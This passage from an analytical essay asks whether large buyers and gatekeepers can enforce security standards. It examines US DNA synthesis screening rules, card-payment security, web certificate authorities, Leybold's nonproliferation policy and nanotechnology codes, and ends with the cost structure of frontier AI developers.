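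The White House first tried federal purchasing rules with its 2024 framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) told researchers that from April 26, 2025, agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy would require them to buy only from suppliers that attested to following the framework. According to the center's instructions for suppliers, they had to screen each stretch of 200 nucleotides but could use any software. In May 2025, soon after the requirement was due to begin, a presidential order called for a revised framework.

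The 2024 framework was short-lived, but it produced some evidence that federal money can change suppliers' behavior. IFP spoke with a German supplier that started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Another European supplier, Eurofins Genomics, declared its compliance in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. These companies had no American regulator to fear, so keeping American customers is a more plausible motive than the threat of regulation (the "shadow of hierarchy").

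By late 2025, only 19 organizations had publicly attested to the framework. Even if all of them made gene-length DNA, they were fewer than one in ten of the companies that did. Others may have attested privately to their customers, as the framework allowed. Nobody checked the statements, a weakness they shared with Responsible Care's self-assessments. According to IFP, later tests showed that some companies that claimed to screen did not screen well enough.

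### NSTM-6: a purchasing rule with tests behind it

The policy of November 5, 2026, known as NSTM-6, keeps the condition on federal money and adds verification. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research, directly or through another organization, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an "Adherent Supplier." The health department, with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff.

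To get on the list, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, a service or program that compares them with known dangerous sequences. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. Reporting will therefore no longer depend entirely on suppliers, few of which had a procedure for it when Kane and Parker asked.

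The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, has the most work to do. It will write the standards for screening and for checking customers, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and verify the screeners. It will also test screeners and suppliers by imitating an attacker, which addresses the main weakness of the 2024 framework. Unlike the auditors under Gujarat's old system, NIST does not depend on fees from the companies it tests.

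NIST's first difficulty is deciding which sequences count as dangerous. When a working group of suppliers and toolmakers compared their judgments, they agreed on 76.4 percent of the sequences, disagreed on 5.1 percent, and considered the remaining 18.5 percent too poorly studied to classify. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* argues that a standard should mark the uncertain sequences openly, so that inspectors do not punish a supplier for a judgment that experts disagree on.

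Under a separate rule, new benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and they may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. The rule does not cover machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised this objection in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

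The penalties fall mainly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it.

These penalties are very large. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year from federal agencies, and one of its laboratories saves $2,000 a year by using a supplier that is not on the list. A five-year ban would cost the university $1.5 billion, so a 1 in 750,000 chance of a ban each year would be enough to cancel out the saving. But officials may hesitate to close down a university's research over one laboratory's purchases, and the penalties will deter very little if nobody expects officials to impose them. They may have more practical effect on purchasing departments,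 which can block orders to any company that is not on the list. These departments do not need to inspect suppliers, and they gain nothing by remaining ignorant about them.

The government can hardly keep the list of suppliers confidential, because thousands of laboratories need to know where they may buy. But attackers can also use the list, a risk that led IFP to oppose such lists.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending on October 11, 2027. At the end of November 2026, the CITI Program advised research organizations to work out how the rule would affect them before the purchasing deadlines. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a later administration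 could revise or abandon it.

### Do federal grantees control enough demand?

Nobody seems to have published the share of synthetic DNA that federally funded researchers buy, and market estimates give only an upper limit. Hovde and colleagues value the American market at $1.6 billion in 2024 and put the American share of the world industry at 55 percent, though the market research they link to gives that figure for all of North America.

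Federal grantees would account for about 28 percent of world demand if they placed half of the American orders, and 55 percent if they placed all of them. Both figures are below the 70 percent critical mass of the invented market, where each supplier needed 30 percent of all orders. In the real market, with some 200 suppliers, the critical mass is probably far higher. A supplier that ignores NSTM-6 can still sell to private American companies and almost everyone abroad, which is more than enough demand to keep it in business.

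Federal buyers can still change the behavior of suppliers that already depend on them. In the invented market, one of the three original suppliers has 33,333 orders a year at a margin of $100 each and a yearly profit of about $333,000. If a fifth of its orders come from federal grantees, losing them would cost it $667,000 a year and turn the profit into a loss, so it has to get on the list unless it can replace those orders.

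But NSTM-6 has no single-homing clause, so the supplier does not have to screen its other customers. It says that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI points out that nothing in it enforces this. The supplier in the example could screen 6,667 federal orders and fill the other 26,667 without screening them. If screening costs $10 an order, that saves it about $267,000 a year, an amount equal to most of its profit.

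Whether suppliers will do this depends on how cheap screening becomes. At $1.18 an order, a supplier would save only about $31,000 by leaving out private customers, and it would have to run two procedures and risk sending a federal order through the wrong one. A single process for everyone might then be cheaper, as it was for the tuna fleet. Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies toward screening all their customers. Spending money to make customer checks cheaper may therefore do as much to get private orders screened as the purchasing rule.

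Neither effect applies to suppliers with no federal customers. NTI expects these companies to have little reason to pay for safeguards, and according to the policy's preamble, responsible suppliers have had to compete with those that skip them.

### A law for every supplier

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced, would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to American customers and would check compliance through audits and adversarial tests. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists several other proposals, including one that would only have NIST develop technical standards and another that would combine mandatory screening with a federal purchasing rule.

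NTI wants Congress to reconcile two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and pass the combined law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The law would apply to suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever their customers are. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners, including on sequences designed with AI.

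Support for a mandate extends well beyond the security organizations. Biologists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter of June 3, 2026, which GEN reprinted as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included David Baker, a 2024 Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that state laws such as California's would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, and that a rule without audits or consequences would amount to a voluntary guideline.

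Major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation, as the theory would predict of companies that already pay for screening and lose sales to others that do not. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes the same incentive, arguing that once many suppliers have adopted a standard, enforcement helps them and burdens their careless competitors. Their support is good evidence that large suppliers can afford to comply, but weaker evidence that small ones can.

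In the model, a law covering all American sales would have the same effect as a single-homing clause, without needing a critical mass. A lax supplier could no longer survive on sales to private American customers. It could still serve the roughly 45 percent of world demand outside North America, much as boats kept netting dolphins along with tuna for buyers who accepted it.

### Could large suppliers capture the rules?

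Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or its largest members, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Established suppliers may favor a mandate because it would raise the cost of entering the market. *Competitive Compliance*, by Hovde and colleagues, tries to answer this suspicion. Rachel Hovde and Scott Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and Anemone Franz is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets.

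They reply that the market is too competitive and fragmented for any company or group to control the rules. The four large suppliers could all afford screening and would keep competing with one another, while the small ones would stay in their specialized markets, where making the DNA is so expensive that screening adds little to the total cost. Free screening software keeps the cost of entry down. Regulators could also adapt the requirements to a company's size, for example by accepting less documentation from a start-up that works closely with each customer.

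Some of these arguments don't address the worry that compliance costs could keep small companies out. Even if four large companies can afford compliance, a small one may not be able to, and companies that compete fiercely on price can still share an interest in excluding others. The burden on small companies depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose that the law requires a yearly audit costing $50,000, which free software would not reduce. A start-up that sells 500 orders at $1,000 each would spend 10 percent of its revenue on the audit, while a bulk supplier with 500,000 orders at $150 each would spend less than 0.1 percent.

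Lighter rules for small suppliers would reduce that burden, but an attacker who found out which companies qualified could order from them to avoid the stricter checks. A public subsidy for audits would protect small suppliers without lowering the standard.

The strongest part of the reply comes from interviews by Hovde and colleagues, in which nearly all the suppliers and scientists said that the biggest cost of screening was not knowing what was good enough. Suppliers cannot tell whether they are spending too much or too little, and scientists cannot predict which company will delay an order. Each company has to work out how much screening is enough, whatever its size, so the uncertainty acts as a fixed cost, and a clear public standard would help the smallest suppliers most.

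Who controls the details of a standard also predicts the risk of capture better than the number of competitors does. The IGSC's members kept control of their protocol, whereas under NSTM-6 a public agency, NIST, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and runs the tests. Suppliers will still influence NIST because they know far more about what is feasible, but a small company can at least see the rule and object to it.

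### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Other governments are also moving toward required screening, mostly through general mandates rather than purchasing rules. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and, according to IFP, named mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy. Its science department has also worked with RAND Europe, a research institute, on a survey about how organizations implement responsible practices such as screening.

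The Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated that a British mandate would produce £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent. IFP gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. Almost all of the benefit comes from making rare disasters less likely, so the estimate depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Hovde and colleagues expect a similar or better ratio in the United States, where larger suppliers can spread their fixed costs over more orders.

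The European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly removes regulation, and New Zealand has introduced screening legislation. Both measures would reach companies that the American government cannot punish, but they would leave a large gap in China, which has a third of the suppliers of gene-length DNA and no screening mandate.

Mehta and Hopkins suggest that screening could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet American rules to sell to American customers. China is the hardest test of that idea. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies buy a growing amount of cheap bulk DNA there. NSTM-6 does not cover these private customers, so a Chinese supplier can keep their business without screening. IFP's figures imply that China has about 66 suppliers of gene-length DNA, but Hovde and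 colleagues reported in January 2026 that only one Chinese company had attested to the American framework.

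## Payment cards, web certificates, vacuum equipment and nanotechnology

Maurer worked out his three conditions from industries such as tuna, coffee and synthetic DNA. An explanation usually fits the cases it was drawn from, so other industries provide a harder test. His list does not include payment cards or web certificates, and Engelhardt and Maurer mention vacuum equipment and nanotechnology only in passing.

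### Payment cards: a rule for millions of shops

A card payment depends on a chain of contracts. The shop has an agreement with a bank called the acquirer, which collects its card payments, and the acquirer has an agreement with a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. Acquirers pass the network's security rules on to shops and to processors, the companies that handle card data for many shops. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the acquirer, which can then recover the fine from the shop or stop it from taking cards.

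Since 2004 the main rule has been the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 requirements cover matters such as encrypting card numbers, limiting staff access to them and testing systems for weaknesses. The largest merchants must pass a yearly assessment, while small ones can usually fill in a questionnaire instead.

Shops depend on the card networks, even though the networks buy nothing from them. Suppose a shop makes a profit of $300,000 on sales of $10 million, and half its sales are by card. If it could no longer take cards, it might lose only a tenth of its card sales, or $500,000. At a margin of 30 percent, that would reduce its profit by $150,000, or half.

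Processors are even more dependent because they have high fixed costs and no business without the networks. In 2005, intruders reached the data of about 40 million cards through the processor CardSystems Solutions. Visa and American Express then announced that they would stop accepting its transactions, and another payments company soon bought CardSystems. Visa was gentler with Heartland Payment Systems in 2009, although the theft there was larger. It removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors but restored it within about two months.

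A network is less likely to cut off a large retail chain, since this would anger cardholders and send sales to rival networks. It also cannot monitor millions of shops, so compliance has been weak. Verizon, a telecommunications company whose consultants assess organizations against the standard, tracks the share that meet every requirement. In 2013 only 11.1 percent did, up from 7.5 percent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). Information Security Buzz reported that the rate rose to 48.4 percent in 2015 and 55.4 percent in 2016. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that it then fell three years in a row, to 27.9 percent in 2019.

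In Verizon's next count, for 2020, the figure recovered to about 43 percent. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) concludes that fewer than half of organizations maintained a robust program while version 3.2.1 of the standard applied, from January 2019 to March 2024.

These rates may understate security, because an organization that fails one check counts the same as one that fails them all. If a company has 200 independent controls and each works 99.5 percent of the time, all 200 will work at once only 37 percent of the time. Verizon's clients may also differ from the many small shops that assess themselves.

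Almost half the organizations that pass an assessment fall out of compliance within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*. Verizon runs interim checks several months before the final one, which reveal companies that attend to their controls only when the yearly assessment approaches. Plants in Gujarat could likewise comply only when an auditor's visit is near.

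Compliance also varied between industries in a way the theory only partly predicts. In Verizon's 2018 report, 77.8 percent of IT service companies complied fully, compared with 56.3 percent of retailers and 38.5 percent of hospitality companies, as eWeek reported. Thin margins alone should have led restaurants and hotels to comply. IT service companies may have done better because they often sell to businesses that can ask for proof of compliance and take their contracts elsewhere. They also employ more people who know how to secure computers.

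Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the organizations whose card-data breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators examine a company much more closely after a theft, and the theft itself often shows that some control had failed. A better test would compare thefts at similar companies that did and did not comply beforehand.

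### The chip-card liability shift

The card networks got clearer results from a rule about who pays for fraud. A thief can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card, but a working copy of a chip is very hard to make because the chip produces a new code for each payment. American shops had little reason to buy terminals that read chips, because the bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in a shop.

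On October 1, 2015, the major card networks shifted the loss to the shop's side of the transaction when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips. This was close to the negligence rule that Varian recommended for weakest-link problems.

It also needed no inspectors, because the record of each payment showed whether the terminal had read a chip, so the network could assign the loss automatically. If a terminal costs $500 and lasts five years, a shop that expects more than $100 a year in counterfeit losses saves money by buying one, even if no one threatens to cut the shop off.

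Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in 2019. By March 2019, counterfeit losses at merchants that had upgraded were 87 percent lower than in September 2015. A fall that large is hard to attribute to selection alone, although Visa had promoted the change and the merchants that upgraded early may have started with the most fraud.

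Chips do not protect payments made by typing a card number into a website. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, which includes online fraud, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total grew about 6 percent in the first full year after the shift.

Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online. If remote fraud had grown by 15 percent, roughly the growth of American online sales that year, it would have reached $3.91 billion. The actual total was $660 million higher, a difference equal to 86 percent of the fall in in-person fraud. This is a rough estimate of displacement, since we cannot tell from a single year's figures whether the same criminals changed methods. But 86 percent is far above the 18 percent that Gonzalez-Navarro found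 for car theft in Mexico, perhaps because a card thief can use a stolen number from home.

The liability shift protected the transactions it covered, but it also gave criminals a reason to look for shops that had not upgraded. The networks gave gas stations until 2021 to upgrade because replacing pumps was expensive, and in 2019 Visa warned that organized groups were attacking fuel merchants.

### Web certificates: gatekeepers that buy nothing

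A web certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. A company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site's address and then signs the certificate. Browser makers decide which authorities' signatures their software will accept.

Web certificates have a weakest-link problem, like DNA screening. Any accepted authority can issue a certificate for almost any website, so a careless authority endangers sites that have never done business with it.

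Certificate authorities have the cost structure that Maurer's theory requires. They need secure equipment, trained staff and regular audits before issuing their first certificate, while each additional certificate costs almost nothing. Competition keeps prices low, and the nonprofit Let's Encrypt has given certificates away since 2015. Websites buy the certificates, but browser makers have power over the authorities because they decide whether those certificates work.

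A browser maker can therefore ruin an authority while controlling far less than the 70 percent critical mass of the invented market. Suppose a shop sells $1 million a year through its website and 15 percent of its customers use one browser. If that browser starts showing a security warning, the shop could lose up to $150,000 in annual sales. A certificate from another authority costs a few hundred dollars or nothing, so the shop will switch even though the other 85 percent of its customers would see no warning.

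Maurer describes a related kind of power at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical rules for the web. Once enough members expect a standard to win, the consortium's leader can adopt it over the remaining objections. Browser makers have even more power because they can write the rule into their own software.

### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's web addresses. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and investigators counted about 300,000 affected IP addresses. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not warn the public. The false Google certificate came to light at the end of August. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt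 in September.

Symantec, an American security company, was too large to remove as quickly as DigiNotar. Google estimated that Symantec's certificates had made up more than 30 percent of all valid ones in 2015, so an immediate ban would have disrupted a large part of the web. In March 2017 Google's engineers accused the company of failing to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. They questioned at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec said the problem affected only 127.

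Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates by late 2018. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30 percent stake in DigiCert. Because Symantec was large, its customers got time to move and it still had a business to sell, but it could not keep that business under its old management.

Entrust, another established authority, lost the trust of major browsers in 2024 without any known attack. Google cited years of rule violations and unfulfilled promises to improve. Chrome stopped accepting Entrust certificates issued after early November 2024, Mozilla took a similar step, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo the following year. Because Entrust was removed for poor compliance alone, and not after a disaster like DigiNotar's, other authorities had reason to take even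 small violations seriously.

Browser makers can act before an attack because they can see what certificate authorities do. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where researchers and website owners can search for mistakes. In Shapiro's terms, the logs raise the chance of detection, and losing browser access is the penalty. Buyers of synthetic DNA have no comparable record of the orders their suppliers have filled for others.

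Kumar and colleagues, in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), used software to find certificates that broke the technical rules. Only 0.02 percent of those issued in 2017 had errors, a steep fall since 2012. Large authorities were responsible for most of the improvement, while many small ones kept making mistakes. The share of certificates that followed the rules was therefore much higher than the share of authorities that did. Most of these errors concern a certificate's format, so the fall does not show how many attacks the rules prevented.

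A criminal who cannot get a certificate for a bank's web address can still register a similar address and get a genuine certificate for it. The certificate is accurate, because the criminal does control that address, but a customer who misreads the address may still hand over a password.

### Shorter certificates and the cost of strict rules

Browser makers are also reducing how long certificates remain valid, because an attacker can use a stolen or mistakenly issued one until it expires. In 2019 most certificate authorities voted against a one-year limit in the forum where they and browser makers set common rules. Apple then went first without an agreement, as Heinz had with dolphin-safe tuna. It announced that Safari would reject certificates issued from September 2020 if they were valid for more than 398 days, and other browser makers followed.

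In April 2025 the forum approved a further reduction with no votes against. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A thief who steals a certificate's secret key at a random point in the certificate's life would have an average of 199 days left to misuse it under the 398-day limit, compared with about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

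Website owners will have to renew certificates about eight times a year, which is practical only if software does it. Browser makers pay little of that cost. The drug companies in Engelhardt and Maurer's model tend to choose too lax a rule, but a gatekeeper that does not pay for security could demand too much. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it has an interest in the rules for competitors. Public discussion of proposed rules and removals limits that risk, but certificate authorities cannot appeal to an equally powerful body.

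### Leybold's refusal to sell

Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, changed its practices without an industry-wide standard. Civilian factories use such equipment, and so do gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. During the 1970s and 1980s, the company supplied nuclear programs outside international safeguards in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa, according to *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002).

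After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors linked two of Leybold's electron beam welders to Iraq's centrifuge program. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) reports that a US attorney opened a criminal investigation into a third welder, which Leybold's American subsidiary had sold to Iraq's military program. Neither American nor German investigations led to a successful prosecution. Leybold denied knowingly helping a weapons program, but conceded that weak export laws and its own staff's attitudes had discouraged careful checks.

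New managers took over in October 1990, and in March 1992 the board published the Leybold Charter, which put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons above commercial interests. Leybold would refuse even a legal export if it had reason to believe the customer would use the product for a nuclear weapon. The company in effect imposed a single-homing clause on itself by applying the rule to every subsidiary and to sales within Germany, so a buyer could not avoid it by ordering through another branch.

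Each major step in a sale required a form. One form had 26 questions about the customer, such as whether an intermediary was involved, whether the customer offered unusually good terms, and whether Leybold's staff could enter the rest of the plant. The shipping department could not release anything without a signature from the central export control office, which handled about 3,500 cases by 1993.

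The refusals cost Leybold tens of millions of German marks in lost business, according to Albright. In 1992 Leybold refused to supply spare parts for about 100 pumps at an Israeli nuclear research center, which replied that no one else could provide compatible heating elements. The company also declined to start up a furnace it had already sold to India's Department of Atomic Energy, and later had to pay the customer a substantial penalty.

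### How much American buying power mattered

Engelhardt and Maurer write that the US government used its purchasing power to force this policy on Leybold. They give the claim one sentence and cite a 2010 work by Ralf Wirtz, who led export control at Leybold's later parent company, but the work is missing from their reference list. Albright's accounts, which draw on a visit to Leybold's headquarters and interviews with its staff, mention no threat to Leybold's government orders.

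Other kinds of American pressure are easier to document. Officials at the Defense Department and the CIA openly criticized Leybold, and the company said it had lost business in the United States and Japan because of bad publicity. American authorities also strongly advised against starting the Indian furnace, although they had no jurisdiction over that work. Bunn's *Countering Nuclear Black Markets by Strengthening Nonproliferation Culture* attributes the new policy to a scandal that threatened the company.

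The size of the American market would have made that threat serious even without government orders. The United States accounted for 40 percent of world demand for vacuum equipment around 1999, according to Industry Today's *Working in a Vacuum*. Suppose a manufacturer sells $500 million of equipment a year, $200 million of it in the United States, and would lose $20 million in sales by refusing suspicious orders. If its margins are the same everywhere, refusing those orders pays for itself when it reduces the chance of losing the American market by more than 10 percentage points.

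Toshiba faced a more explicit version of this threat in the 1980s. After a subsidiary falsified export documents to sell precision machine tools to the Soviet Union, an American senator proposed banning all of Toshiba from the US market for five years. Bunn describes a similar overhaul of Toshiba's export controls afterward. The pressure on both companies seems closer to the shadow of hierarchy than to an anchor firm moving its orders.

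Governments can also reward careful exporters. Wirtz's *Global Trade Control* (2011) lists simplified procedures among the privileges of companies that comply with export rules. Such benefits may help a policy last after a scandal fades. In 2017, 25 years after the charter, Leybold was still asking customers to declare how they would use its products (*Declaration of the Enduser*, 2017).

### Shopping around for a pump

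Leybold's charter did not bind its competitors, so a buyer it refused could try another manufacturer. Some buyers also tried Leybold again under another name. After Leybold turned down a request from India, the same request came from a trading company in Bangkok and then from a firm in Moscow. Leybold's database of past inquiries helped it refuse both.

*Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes how a large European vacuum manufacturer detected a similar attempt in 2006. A trading company that the manufacturer suspected of buying for Pakistan's nuclear program sent identical requests for pumps and repair kits to several of its sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France. A company in Dubai sent a matching request to the manufacturer's offices in Germany and Singapore. The request might have looked ordinary to a single office,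 but the central export control office saw the pattern, told the agents not to fill the requests and notified the authorities.

The illicit requests that office was looking for made up less than a tenth of 1 percent of the manufacturer's inquiries. Suppose the office receives 100,000 inquiries, 100 of them illicit, and a check catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the legitimate ones. The check will flag 90 illicit inquiries and 1,998 legitimate ones, so only about 4 percent of its warnings will be correct. Repeated requests to different offices provide the extra evidence needed to identify the illicit ones. Competing manufacturers would have to share their inquiries to detect a buyer that goes from one company to the next.

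Bunn suggests that global companies could extend the checks by demanding them from small suppliers that depend on their orders. This is the mechanism Maurer describes, but Bunn is recommending it, not reporting that it happened in the vacuum industry. In its *Compliance Key Areas*, Leybold's competitor Pfeiffer Vacuum commits to obeying export law, but the document lacks the Leybold Charter's promise to refuse some legal sales. The known results of Leybold's policy are therefore refused orders and lost revenue. How far the policy slowed any weapons program is unknown, because refused buyers may have obtained the equipment elsewhere.

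### Nanotechnology: codes without a clear danger

Nanotechnology uses materials with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometers across, too small to see with an ordinary microscope. In the 2000s some scientists and campaigners worried that such tiny particles might harm workers, consumers or wildlife. The main concern was accidental exposure rather than deliberate attack, so the case cannot show whether attackers move to weaker suppliers, but it does help show what happens when companies write rules for a danger they cannot yet define.

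In 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a framework for assessing the risks of nanomaterials. A British group that included the Royal Society and an industry association then wrote the Responsible Nano Code, which set out seven general principles. In a short review, Loke judged nanotechnology companies' efforts at self-governance unsuccessful and linked the failure to the lack of a salient risk. A voluntary government program provides some numbers.

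In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report the nanomaterials they made or used. By early 2009, 29 companies and associations had reported on about 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to more detailed testing. The agency estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely on the market had gone unreported. Reporting information is much less demanding than following a code of conduct, so the low response suggests that companies saw little to gain from taking part.

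In 2006, about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found no nanoparticles in the spray, although the incident had looked like the kind that prompts an industry to act. Companies could not easily design a check when it was unclear which materials caused harm, at what dose, or even which products contained them.

A lack of interested buyers may not fully explain why the codes failed. Engelhardt and Maurer list nanotechnology among the industries where large companies demanded standards, and in 2008 Swiss retailers adopted a code that required suppliers to provide information about nanomaterials. But these buyers may have left the details to their suppliers, as AstraZeneca did with DNA screening, and a buyer that asks for a standard without specifying one has no clear reason to cancel an order.

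Even a determined buyer would have had limited leverage, because nanotechnology is a set of techniques rather than a single market. Suppose a cosmetics company buys 40 percent of a supplier's zinc oxide for sunscreen, but sunscreen accounts for only 10 percent of the supplier's sales. If the company moved its orders, the supplier would lose 4 percent of its revenue, and the threat of such a move would put no pressure on companies that make coatings or carbon nanotubes. Governments eventually imposed narrower duties themselves. The European Union has required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics since 2013, and the United States made some reporting compulsory in 2017.

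### What best predicts the results

| Case | Fixed costs | Who can cut a company off | Who pays for the harm | Can attackers go elsewhere? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Low for small shops, high for processors | Card networks, through acquirers | Banks or merchants, depending on network rules | Yes, especially online | Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at upgraded shops, but fewer than half of assessed organizations kept up full PCI DSS compliance |
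| Web certificates | High compared with the cost of one more certificate | Any major browser maker | Mostly website users | Yes, to a careless authority or an imitation website | Browser makers removed small and large authorities, and technical errors became rare |
| Vacuum equipment | High | Governments that control access to a large market | Mostly the public | Yes, to competitors or through middlemen | Leybold refused many legal orders, with an unknown effect on weapons programs |
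| Nanotechnology | Varied widely | Nobody across the whole field | Workers, consumers and the public | Does not apply to accidents | Voluntary codes and reporting gained little hold |

The best predictor of these results is whether someone can both see violations and cut off the company responsible. Browser makers can do both. Card networks could see which terminals read chips, but not whether each shop kept its stored data secure, and compliance was higher for chips than for data security. Leybold changed its policy after weapons inspections and publicity exposed its exports and put its access to a major market at risk. In nanotechnology, nobody had comparable power or a clear violation to look for.

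High fixed costs are consistent with how the certificate authorities and Leybold behaved, but they do not explain why small shops bought chip terminals. Browser makers and card networks act as gatekeepers even though they buy nothing from the companies they govern, which suggests that Maurer's large customers are only one kind of gatekeeper. A gatekeeper can also change behavior without excluding anyone, as the card networks did by assigning losses.

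Four cases are too few to establish this as a general rule. If five possible explanations each had an even chance of matching each result, at least one would match all four by luck about 28 percent of the time. The cases are also well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, and only nanotechnology is a clear failure. Like Maurer's sample, they leave out industries where a gatekeeper could have imposed a standard but never tried.

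## Does the market for advanced AI meet the conditions?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have very high fixed costs and depend on a few large customers, much like the suppliers in Maurer's theory. But they earn a large margin on each sale, and an attacker who cannot use their models can often download another model that is only a few months behind.

Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its figures may be a poor guide to a rival that sells mainly to consumers or belongs to a larger company, as Google DeepMind does.

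### The cost of leading and the cost of catching up

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The $9.7 billion is close to a fixed cost, because training the same models for half as many customers would have cost about as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, puts the company's total computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Our latest work*).

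It is harder to say whether margins are thin. Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, and its other costs, most of them fixed, came to slightly more than the remaining 85 cents. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, or 8 percent of revenue, but an operating loss for the half year. So the margin on each sale is high, but a leading developer still needs a very large volume of sales to survive.

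A developer that only wants to match last year's best model can spend much less. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

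These figures measure the cost of running a model, so they are only indirect evidence about the cost of building one. But a follower can also save money by copying published methods and avoiding the leaders' failed experiments. The table shows how the critical mass changes if the fixed cost of matching today's best model falls to a fifth of its level each year. It assumes a market of $200 billion a year in which a developer keeps 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers.

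| A lax developer that matches | Yearly fixed cost | Sales it needs | Share strict buyers must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best model, today | $40 billion | $50 billion | 75% |
| The same model, a year later | $8 billion | $10 billion | 95% |
| The same model, two years later | $1.6 billion | $2 billion | 99% |

Strict buyers might therefore keep a lax developer out of the lead, but they would have to make up almost the whole market to keep it from catching up. How much its catching up matters depends on the danger. A model that could help with a serious attack today could still do so in two years, unless defenders have adapted by then.

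### Could a customer ruin a developer?

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports. More than 11,900 customers pay at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 of them pay more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina 2026). The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

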